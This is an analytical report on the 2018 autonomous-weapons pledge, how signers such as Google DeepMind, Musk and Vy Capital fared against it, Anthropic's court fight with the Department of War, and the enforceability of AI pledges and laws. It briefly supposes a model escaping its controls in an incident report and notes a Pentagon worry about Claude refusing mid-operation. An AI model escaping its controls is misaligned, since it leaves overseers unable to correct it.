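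Negotiators reached a compromise at about 4.30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. Tegmark complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue", as quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

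The compromise is a small advance on 2021 because the states must now produce a text, not merely consider proposals. But the countries that blocked a treaty can do so again in 2028. The delay also matters more than it would have in 2015, when the philosopher Peter Asaro argued in Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* for an agreement before the weapons threatened global security. Activists now say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts, although no army has deployed them widely.

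Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. They might have enough support, since 163 states backed an October 2026 UN resolution calling for negotiations. Russia regards talks outside the CCW as counterproductive. A treaty without the main military powers would not bind them, but it could make the weapons less respectable and harder to sell, which is part of what the pledge's signers hoped to achieve by "stigmatizing" the arms race.

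## Defence work by companies that signed the 2018 pledge

With no treaty in force, nobody enforces the 2018 pledge, and outsiders can only compare the signers' later work with what they promised. Four questions settle most cases:

- Did the organisation itself sign?
- Is the later work military?
- Does the system select and attack people without a human decision?
- Did the organisation participate in or support developing, making, trading or using it?

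An organisation has breached the text of the pledge only if all four answers are yes. A signer that keeps to the wording still departs from the spirit of the pledge if it helps make such weapons easier to build or more respectable, because the signers wanted to stigmatise them. Other defence work, such as software that schedules truck repairs, is lawful and outside the pledge.

| Organisation | Signed? | Military work | Attacks people without a human decision? | Participation or support? | Result |
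|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Gemini models on classified Pentagon networks | Not known | Yes, if the Pentagon uses Gemini this way and DeepMind knows | No known breach; a departure from the spirit |
| Google | No | Same contract | Not known | Sells the models | Not bound |
| Clearpath Robotics | Yes | Vehicles for army research | No | No | Never covered |
| University College London | Yes | Research with military funding | No | No | Never covered |
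| Vy Capital | Yes | Investment in xAI | Depends on a drone contest | Only if investing counts | Unclear |
| SpaceX and xAI | No, but Elon Musk did | The same drone contest | Possibly | Yes, as developers | Companies not bound; Musk might be in breach |
| Anthropic | No | Claude in Pentagon systems | Banned by its contract terms | Refused | Not bound, but kept a similar rule |

### Google's weapons policy up to 2025

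DeepMind signed the pledge a few weeks after a dispute between Google and its staff over the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify vehicles and other objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work, and in June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew its contract when it expired in 2019. Maven did not breach the pledge, because Google had not signed and human analysts reviewed what the software found.

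That same month Google published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. This rule was broader than the pledge because it also covered weapons under full human control, but it was easier to undo because Google could change its own policy at any time. While the rule lasted, it hardly mattered whether DeepMind's pledge also bound Google.

TIME reported in August 2024 that about 200 people at DeepMind, roughly 5 per cent of the staff, had signed a letter that May asking the company's leaders to end military contracts. They were worried about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement under which Google and Amazon supply Israel with cloud computing and AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, Google had maintained that Nimbus was not intended for sensitive weapons or intelligence work. No public evidence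 shows that a weapon running on Nimbus selects and attacks people by itself, so the agreement does not show a breach of the pledge.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the commitment on weapons from its principles. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, defended the new version by arguing that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. The principles still include human oversight and respect for international law and human rights (Hindustan Times, *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*).

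Hassabis publicly defended dropping a rule that was stricter than the pledge he had signed. This did not break his promise, because rewriting a policy is not the same as working on a weapon, but it is hard to reconcile with the aim of stigmatising an arms race.

### The Pentagon contract of 2026

In late April 2026 Google allowed the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. On 1 May the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since 2025) listed Google among eight companies with such agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google DeepMind, which signed the 2018 pledge, develops Gemini, so the armed forces were now using a signer's main product.

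According to IBTimes UK, the contract restricts the use of Gemini in autonomous weapons, including for selecting targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Depending on what counts as "appropriate", this could still allow weapons covered by DeepMind's pledge. The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every target. If a commander ordered a group of drones to attack any armed man they found in a certain valley during the next hour, the Pentagon could regard her order as sufficient human judgement. The drones would still choose whom to kill, and the signers promised to have no part in that.

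IBTimes UK notes that the reporting does not establish that Google's models independently select targets. Google might not know if they did. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who resigned from DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have "limited visibility" into the Pentagon's uses and no right to veto them. The lack of evidence is therefore less reassuring than it would be for a product used in public.

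A more likely use is software that proposes targets to a person. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said an operator with hundreds of AI-selected targets and little time can hardly check them for errors. Supplying such software would not breach the pledge, but it would depart from the pledge's spirit if the person's approval had become a formality.

### The staff protests

About 600 Google employees signed a petition in April asking the company to stay out of classified military work, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June. He later wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign. Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director left over the contracts in the same month.

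Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned from DeepMind in October. She had used machine learning to help electricity grids route power, according to HR NEWS, in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. In February she had helped organise a demonstration outside DeepMind's office with banners such as "No AI in the kill chain". According to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she left because of current military contracts, not because she feared an AI apocalypse. She thought that talk of "rogue" models lets managers avoid responsibility for decisions they are making now.

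Liguori's work on power grids did not support autonomous weapons, so she could have stayed at Google without breaking even a strict reading of the pledge. She objected to the company as a whole, and to much more than the pledge covers, including Google's work for Israel, which she considers complicity in genocide. Israel rejects the charge of genocide, and Google rejects the premise that its technology is used to harm civilians.

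Google says it reviews public-sector contracts against its principles, has channels for staff to raise concerns and forbids retaliation. The protests have achieved less than the 2018 protest, which led Google to give up Maven within months. Liguori concluded that petitions were not enough and told Democracy Now! that staff should have gone on strike.

### Whether DeepMind's promise survives

The Future of Life Institute still lists Google DeepMind first among the organisations that signed the pledge, which has no end date. But DeepMind has changed since 2018, when it was a separate research company in the same group as Google. In 2023 it merged with Google Brain, which had never signed, and it has since made the models that Google sells.

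One could argue that the promise lapsed with the merger. Many of the people now at Google DeepMind had no say in the promise, and Google, which signs the contracts, never agreed to it. A subsidiary also cannot veto its parent's sales.

The case that the pledge still applies is stronger. The laboratory has kept its name and its head, and nobody is known to have withdrawn the signature. If reorganising a company ended its promises, its managers could escape any commitment by reorganising. The pledge is not a legal contract, but companies that merge normally inherit each other's contracts for the same reason.

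The remaining promise covers only DeepMind's own conduct. Google never made that promise, so it can sell Gemini to anyone without breaking it. DeepMind would breach the pledge if it learned that the Pentagon had built Gemini into a weapon that chooses human targets and kept developing Gemini for the Pentagon, because it would then be knowingly supporting that weapon. If DeepMind never learned of such a use, whether it breached the pledge would depend on whether "support" includes a duty to ask, which the pledge does not define. Google could protect its subsidiary by copying the pledge's wording into the contract and reserving a right to inspect, which Kirsch says it does not have.

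The individual signatures raise a similar problem. More than 20 signatories gave Google as their employer, and more than 15 were from DeepMind. Each made a personal promise, which a merger or change of policy does not affect. An engineer among them who still works on Gemini has the same reason as the laboratory to ask where the model will be used, but is much less likely to get an answer.

### The drone-swarm contest

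In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a six-month contest with a $100 million prize for software that lets a person direct drone swarms by voice. Planned later phases include finding targets and finally attacking them, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

Whether the pledge covers such a system depends on what the operator can order. If she orders it to "destroy the three launchers beside the bridge", a person has chosen the targets. The same product could probably also carry out the order "destroy anything that comes out of the forest", in which case the software would select the targets and might hit vehicles with people in them.

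Google entered and passed the first selection, but told the government on 11 February that it was leaving. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. Both explanations may be true, but the review suggests that somebody at Google saw an ethical problem. By leaving, Google kept DeepMind out of the project most likely to break its promise. Two months later, Google accepted the classified contract, which would make it much harder for the company to learn whether its models were controlling drones.

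SpaceX and xAI, which had announced their merger in early February, also entered. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported that they were working together on the whole project. xAI was among the companies that advanced, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. Neither company had signed the pledge.

Musk signed the pledge, and a promise about his own conduct includes what he tells his companies to do. If they develop a system that picks human targets, he will have participated in its development, which the pledge covers even if no army uses the system. The public evidence does not establish whether they have. Several defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate commands and should not control how the drones behave, and TechRadar's *Pentagon launches high-stakes AI drone swarm challenge* notes that the full terms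 of the companies' involvement are undisclosed. At the least, entering a contest that leads to attacks on targets clearly departs from the spirit of the pledge.

Vy Capital, an investment firm that signed the pledge as an organisation, also has a financial link to the contest. In May 2024 xAI named it among the investors in a $6 billion funding round. The investment came well before the contest, so Vy Capital could not have known how xAI would use the money. But if "support" in the pledge includes funding, a signer that invests more in a company after it starts building such weapons would have trouble defending that decision.

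OpenAI, which had not signed the pledge either, limited its part in the contest to functions such as voice control and excluded weapons integration and target selection. Those limits would not have been enough for a signer, because supplying voice control for a swarm that chooses its own victims is supporting the swarm in any ordinary sense, even if another company wrote the targeting software.

### Clearpath and other signers

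Clearpath Robotics called for a ban on "killer robots" in August 2014, four years before the pledge, although it was doing military research for Canada and other countries. It said it would keep supplying military customers with autonomous systems for purposes such as logistics and reconnaissance. The US Army Research Laboratory, for example, has used Clearpath's vehicles to study how robots can drive themselves over rough ground.

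These military vehicles choose their own route but do not attack anyone. Clearpath's founder Ryan Gariepy made a similar distinction in 2018, when Conn quoted him urging governments to avoid "systems whose sole use is the deployment of lethal force". The distinction is imperfect, because armed robots also need to cross rough ground, and an army could apply what it learned from Clearpath's vehicles to a weapon. But if that counted as supporting lethal autonomous weapons, so would most research on mobile robots, and hardly any robot maker could keep the pledge.

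In October 2022 Clearpath and five other companies, including Boston Dynamics, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or support others in doing so, according to Fortune (2022). This promise goes further than the 2018 pledge in one way, because it also rules out a gun that a soldier fires by remote control. A year later Rockwell Automation, an American maker of industrial equipment, bought Clearpath. Like DeepMind, Clearpath now has a parent company that is not on the pledge's list of signatories. This matters less in Clearpath's case because there are no known reports of anyone turning its robots into autonomous weapons.

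University College London also signed the pledge while belonging to a research alliance on data analysis that the US Army Research Laboratory and the British Ministry of Defence had been funding since 2016. Some of the alliance's papers were on the mathematics of machine learning. The pledge does not forbid taking money from a defence ministry, so this work was outside its scope.

The software company Lucid.ai set itself a stricter rule. In a statement published in *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018), it said it would not allow anyone to use its AI for weaponry of any kind. But there is no known case of Lucid turning down a particular military contract. Google never signed the pledge, but its exit from the drone contest is still the best-documented withdrawal from weapons work.

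### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

Anthropic did not exist in 2018 and isn't on the pledge's list of organisations, though the pledge is still open for signature. It put a similar rule into its contracts. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion.

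Anthropic's reasons differ from those of the pledge's signers. Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. He could drop his objection if the technology improved, whereas the signers said that a machine should never make the decision to take a human life. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic also submitted a proposal to the drone-swarm contest during its negotiations with the Pentagon. The bid did not necessarily contradict Anthropic's rule, since voice control can leave the choice of targets to a person, but it shows that Anthropic was not trying to avoid all weapons work.

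In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept the terms. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Max Tegmark said during the dispute that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy", and called on lawmakers to put such limits into law.

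Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled for the company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found the designation was invalid under one statute and was an unconstitutional attempt to punish Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

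On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two statutes define the risk differently. The statute in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might compromise a system, while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might. The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. It also decided that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The California court drew the opposite conclusion about the government's motive from the same facts.

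According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority pointed to an agency where Claude would not answer researchers' questions, and to Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would break its terms. The department feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. That concern is reasonable, but an army can address it by buying from another supplier. The dispute was over whether the department could also forbid its contractors to use Claude in their work for it. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

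The ruling matters to signers of the pledge because a promise is easiest to keep when it is also a contract term. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may now be able to exclude other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Google accepted the "any lawful government purpose" wording less than two months after Hegseth's declaration. Google would have noticed what happened to Anthropic, but the timing does not prove that it feared the same treatment.

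On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the ruling is overturned, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and order contractors to remove it from their military work.

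## How far the statements bound anyone

The five statements of 2015 to 2018 were not part of any contract. Anthropic's limits on military use were contract terms, so the Pentagon had to accept them, renegotiate or stop using Claude. The table compares what each statement required of its signers, and the last row adds the accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

| Text | Signed by | Whose conduct it covers | Precision of the duty | Who checks | Cost of a breach | How to withdraw |
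|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research letter, 2015 | Individuals | Nobody's | No duty, only a view of what research is worth doing | Nobody | No breach possible | No procedure |
| Weapons letter, 2015 | Individuals | Governments', by implication | A ban, without details | Nobody | No breach possible by a signer | No procedure |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Individuals | Mostly that of unnamed developers | General aims, without tests or dates | Nobody | Criticism | An email address for corrections |
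| Founders' letter, 2017 | Company founders and directors | States' | A request to find solutions, and an offer of advice | Nobody | Criticism, if a founder refused to advise | No procedure |
| Weapons pledge, 2018 | Organisations and individuals | The signers' own | A clear promise with an undefined word, "support" | Nobody | Criticism | No procedure |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies and President Trump | The companies' own | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The auditor | Nothing in law | Not known |

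The Future of Life Institute marks some signatures as "verified", which means only that it has confirmed the person signed, not that anyone monitors the signers. According to its lists for the research letter and the 2015 weapons letter, it has either been in direct contact with the person or found a public declaration online. Every published signature, verified or not, also goes through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by staff.

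It would have been awkward for the institute to judge signers' conduct, because Elon Musk, who had just signed the pledge, was on its board (Fortune 2018).

None of the five texts has a formal procedure for withdrawing. On the page for the principles, the Future of Life Institute invites people to write in if their signature was "added in error" or if they have other concerns about its appearance. A signer who had changed his mind could presumably use the same address, but his name would simply disappear from a list of thousands. Requiring public notice would have been more useful. For example, if an organisation had to announce its withdrawal from the weapons pledge six months in advance, its staff and customers would have time to object or leave.

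### Whether a court could enforce them

A contract normally requires each side to give something in return for what it gets. The signers of the 2018 pledge promised to have no part in lethal autonomous weapons, but nobody paid them or promised them anything in return. A lawyer could argue that they exchanged promises with one another, since they asked others to "join us in this pledge". Some American courts have enforced promises of money to charities on the similar ground that one donor's promise encouraged the next.

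The argument that the pledge legally bound its signers is weak because none of them made their promise conditional on anyone else's. DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), a notice from an American military information centre, describes them as having "pledged individually". A judge would also have to decide what "support" means in the pledge before finding a breach. The argument would be weaker still for the Asilomar principles, which contain no promises.

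American courts can sometimes enforce a promise made for nothing in return if somebody reasonably relied on it. Suppose an engineer in California chose to work at DeepMind because it had signed the pledge, turning down a job that paid $50,000 a year more, and later found out that she was working on a weapon that selects human targets. She would have to show that DeepMind should have expected people to rely on the pledge, and that only enforcing it would avoid an injustice. Hers is probably the strongest case anyone could bring, but a court would be more likely to award her the lost salary than to order DeepMind to stop building the weapon.

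The same engineer in London, where DeepMind has its headquarters, would probably have no claim. Since *Combe v Combe* (1951), English courts have generally accepted this kind of reliance as a defence, but not as grounds for suing. Delay can also defeat a claim. A jury decided that Musk had waited too long to sue OpenAI over its founding purpose.

Consumer-protection law is more promising because it doesn't require a bargain. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often used this power against firms that broke their own privacy policies. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier settlement by misleading users about their control over their data. A company would take a similar risk if it falsely advertised that its chatbot was never used to select human targets.

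Ethical statements can also fall under these laws. In 2002 California's Supreme Court allowed the activist Marc Kasky to sue Nike over its public defence of working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court treated Nike's statements as commercial speech, which the state's false advertising laws cover. Nike settled for $1.5 million the following year, so no court decided whether the statements were false. California's voters narrowed the law in 2004, and private plaintiffs can now sue only if they lost money because of the deception.

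The Asilomar principles would still be hard to use in such a case, because "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible" is an opinion about the world, not a claim about a product. The pledge is closer to a factual claim, but the FTC would have to show that it mattered to customers, and someone who uses Gemini to write emails may never have heard of it. Consumer law also punishes deception rather than a change of policy. Google openly dropped its own rule against weapons in 2025, and customers who disliked the new policy could go elsewhere.

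Securities law protects investors against false statements. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued under it after the company's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 over breaches of its code of conduct and the share price fell. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2017 because it regarded such a code as "inherently aspirational", so publishing the code did not amount to telling investors that everyone obeyed it. The Asilomar principles are even more aspirational than a code of conduct that a company imposes on its own staff.

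Investors must also have lost money, but a signer's share price might rise if it won a large weapons contract in breach of the pledge.

Company safety policies have more legal weight once they appear in stock market documents. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over an important false statement in its registration documents without proving that it meant to deceive. This may help explain why Anthropic amended its filing in November 2026 to say that it had met its threshold for AI research. The law required Anthropic to be accurate about the threshold, but not to slow down after reaching it.

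### Reputation and staff pressure

A company that breaks a public promise can lose the trust of customers, employees and politicians, but only if they find out. In 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing a full account of its safety testing. In August of that year, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments it had accepted in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The two sides disagreed partly about whether making an "experimental" version publicly available counted as a release. The complaint drew attention but led to no penalty, and it would have been harder to dismiss if the promise had been more exact.

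Employees know more about a company's conduct than outsiders and can do more to disrupt it. Google employees helped end the company's work on Project Maven in 2018, but in 2026 they could not stop its classified Pentagon contract. Staff pressure probably works best when employees can get jobs elsewhere and can see what their work is used for, which is hard to see on classified networks.

A written pledge makes it easier for employees to protest, because demanding that managers keep their word is less confrontational than demanding a new policy. This effect is real, but nobody can measure it separately from the moral objections employees would have had anyway.

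### Evidence on codes and voluntary commitments

The best-known experiment on the subject suggests that reading a code of ethics changes little. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical choices at work. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, and observed no effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

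With only 168 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect. It also measured only what people said they would do about hypothetical problems. The participants had not publicly promised to follow the code, and someone who has signed a pledge in front of colleagues may feel more bound by it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the Asilomar principles, which most people at an AI company would only have read, than about the 2018 pledge.

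The Asilomar principles had no enforcement, which was typical of their time. In *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Gutierrez and Marchant counted 634 sets of AI principles, standards, codes and similar programmes from 2001 to 2019. Only about three in ten publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcing or implementing them. The share with working enforcement could be lower, because some organisations may not use the mechanisms they mention, or a little higher, because some may discipline members in private.

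More recent studies cover companies' own promises. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined 16 companies that had accepted eight commitments under President Biden, the first companies doing so in July 2023, and scored each on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their models against theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

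A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, not that they found a breach. The difference matters most for security, since a company has good reasons not to publish how it guards its models. Still, a commitment does little to reassure outsiders who cannot check it, and the researchers recommended that companies disclose how they meet their promises in a form others can verify.

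The Seoul commitments led to more published safety documents than the Asilomar principles did. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks that 12 companies had published since the Seoul summit, using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. The fairly specific promise to publish a framework by a certain date therefore changed what many companies published, but it did much less for the quality of the contents, which it left largely to each company.

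Four of nine companies had not answered the Future of Life Institute's survey when it graded them in July 2026, which suggests that cooperation with outside checks was still uneven a year later. However, the companies had not promised to answer that survey, so their failure to do so is not a breach either. To measure the effect of promising, researchers would need to compare companies that made a promise with similar companies that didn't, and none of these studies does that.

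### How the 1975 conference got its force

The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had shown that a voluntary halt can work for a short time. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Laboratories appear to have complied until the conference the following February. Only a few groups had the skills to do the experiments, they knew one another, and a scientist who broke the halt would have revealed it by publishing the results.

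Like the AI principles, the recommendations of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA were not binding at first. That changed in June 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) based the rules for its grants on them. The NIH banned the most dangerous experiments and restricted the rest. Universities had to set up committees to review the work. A later revision extended the rules to all recombinant DNA research at any institution that received NIH money for such research. An institution that ignored the rules could lose its funding.

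At least one scientist was penalized for a violation. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval. He lost federal grants and gave up his post as head of a division. No one has faced a comparable penalty for departing from an Asilomar AI principle.

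The NIH could not bind private companies to its guidelines unless they took its money. Congress considered bills in 1977 that would have extended the rules to these companies, but passed none. Some companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made them compulsory for every laboratory in the city.

This gap in the 1976 rules would be the main problem if a government tried to copy them for AI. The NIH paid for much of the work it wanted to control, whereas the leading AI developers depend on investors and customers. A grant condition would bind university researchers but not the companies that train the most capable models. Governments would have to use something else the companies need, such as market access, advanced chips or public contracts. The American government has used its buying power in the AI industry, but in Anthropic's case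 it did so to remove a restriction.

### California's two resolutions

California's legislature has endorsed the Asilomar principles once, although one database suggests that it did so twice.

Assemblyman Kevin Kiley introduced the first resolution, ACR 215, in April 2018, and it had 73 sponsors. The Senate adopted it by 39 votes to none on 30 August, and the Secretary of State entered it in the official record on 7 September, according to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018). It was a concurrent resolution, which expresses the legislature's opinion and does not go to the governor for signature. The Future of Life Institute called it "legislation" in an announcement, but acknowledged there that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

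Supporters also hoped for different things from the resolution. Kiley expected the endorsement to help reinforce "California's competitive edge" in AI. Jessica Cussins, who worked on AI policy at the institute, wanted new norms to counteract "dangerous race dynamics". Because the resolution imposed no duties, it could satisfy both.

Assemblyman Josh Hoover introduced a nearly identical resolution, ACR 96, in June 2023. It asked the legislature to express "its support for the 23 Asilomar AI Principles as guiding values" for developing AI and for public policy. According to CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), the Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to none on 14 August. The Senate sent it to its Judiciary Committee nine days later, and it got no further.

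Databases record different outcomes for the California Legislature's resolution. AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, marks it as enacted on 30 November 2024. CalMatters lists it as "Failed", and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists it as "Engrossed - Dead", meaning it passed one chamber but failed in the other.

The official record shows that the legislature did not adopt ACR 96. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists it among the measures that the Senate returned "without further action" on 30 November 2024, when the two-year session ended. AGORA probably mistook the date of this last entry for the date of adoption. Only the 2018 resolution therefore expresses the legislature's position.

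The Assembly's analysis of ACR 96 shows that little was at stake. The resolution's author accepted that the principles were "not legally binding", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023). No organisation registered support or opposition, although AI companies and their critics regularly fight over bills in Sacramento. The analysis also credits the principles with promoting AI that benefits the environment, which none of the 23 mentions. Hoover listed fairness among their values, but no principle covers it. Legislators would probably have read the text more carefully if they had expected to apply it.

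CalMatters' *AJR 6* (2023) describes a resolution in the California legislature that cited the Asilomar principles in urging the US government to impose a moratorium like the one proposed in the pause letter of March 2023. A moratorium was a much more demanding request than anything in the principles. A committee received the resolution in May 2023 and never acted on it.

On 23 August 2023, the day ACR 96 went to the committee where it stalled, another resolution entered the official record. CalMatters' *SCR 17* (2023) records that the legislature affirmed the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and committed itself to "examining and implementing those principles" in its own laws and policies. This was also only a resolution, but it set the legislature a task. It may have made a second endorsement of the Asilomar list seem unnecessary, though nobody is known to have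 given this as the reason ACR 96 stalled.

### From failure transparency to incident reports

California later turned some general ideas about AI safety into legal duties. After the governor vetoed the stricter *SB 1047* (CalMatters, 2024) in September 2024, the state passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Both laws require companies to report serious failures. The table compares them with the seventh Asilomar principle, under which it should be possible to find out why an AI system caused harm.

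| | Principle 7 | SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Nobody named | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the EU presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Trigger | Any harm | A "critical safety incident", such as an injury after people lose control of a model | A "serious incident", such as a death or major disruption of critical infrastructure |
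| Deadline | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; between 2 and 15 days for a first report under the code |
| Explanation of the cause | Should be possible | Not required in the report | An analysis of root causes under the code |
| Who receives it | Not specified | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
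| Highest fine | None | $1 million per violation, for companies with revenue above $500 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The laws supply most of what the principle lacked, but they are narrower. Principle 7 covers a bank's software that wrongly rejects a loan, whereas SB 53 mainly covers deaths, injuries and disasters. SB 53 also requires the developer to report what happened, but not to explain why. Of the three, the EU's code comes closest to the principle's central idea, since it calls for an account of what the model produced, what led to that output and which safeguards failed.

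The public learns less than regulators do. California exempts individual incident reports from its public-records law and plans to publish anonymised summaries. Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of how a model escaped its controls could help people reproduce the failure. But an injured person might have to sue to learn what went wrong.

SB 53 also makes safety policies, which had been voluntary, mandatory for developers with revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and California's attorney general can seek a fine if they don't. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The act also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, which should make it less risky for them to pressure their employers.

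A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million in about ten minutes, so a single Californian fine of that size would hardly affect its decisions. A European fine of 3 per cent of the same revenue would be $1.5 billion. The European Commission has had the power to impose such fines on these developers only since August 2026, so it is too early to tell how willing it is to use that power.

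Neither law has a known documented link to principle 7, despite the similarity. The legislators behind SB 53 drew on a report from experts the governor convened after his veto. Incident reporting was already routine in aviation and medicine, which are likelier sources for the laws than the principle is.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. According to NDTV Profit, he called the accord "morally binding". No court can enforce it.

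The accord is still stronger than the Asilomar principles in two ways. The companies themselves signed it, so Google cannot reply that only a subsidiary or an employee agreed. An outside auditor is also supposed to check their conduct, which nobody did for any of the five earlier texts. Its enforcement is weaker than that of SB 53, which lets an attorney general who is not a signatory take a company to court. The consequences of a bad audit under the accord depend on the companies and on a president who had rejected a slowdown two weeks earlier.

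The audits could have legal effects that the accord itself does not. If a company told investors or customers that it had passed an audit it had failed, it would be making a false statement of fact, which is much easier to challenge than a failure to meet an aspiration. The companies could also write the accord's controls into the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53. California could then fine the largest of them for not following their own frameworks.
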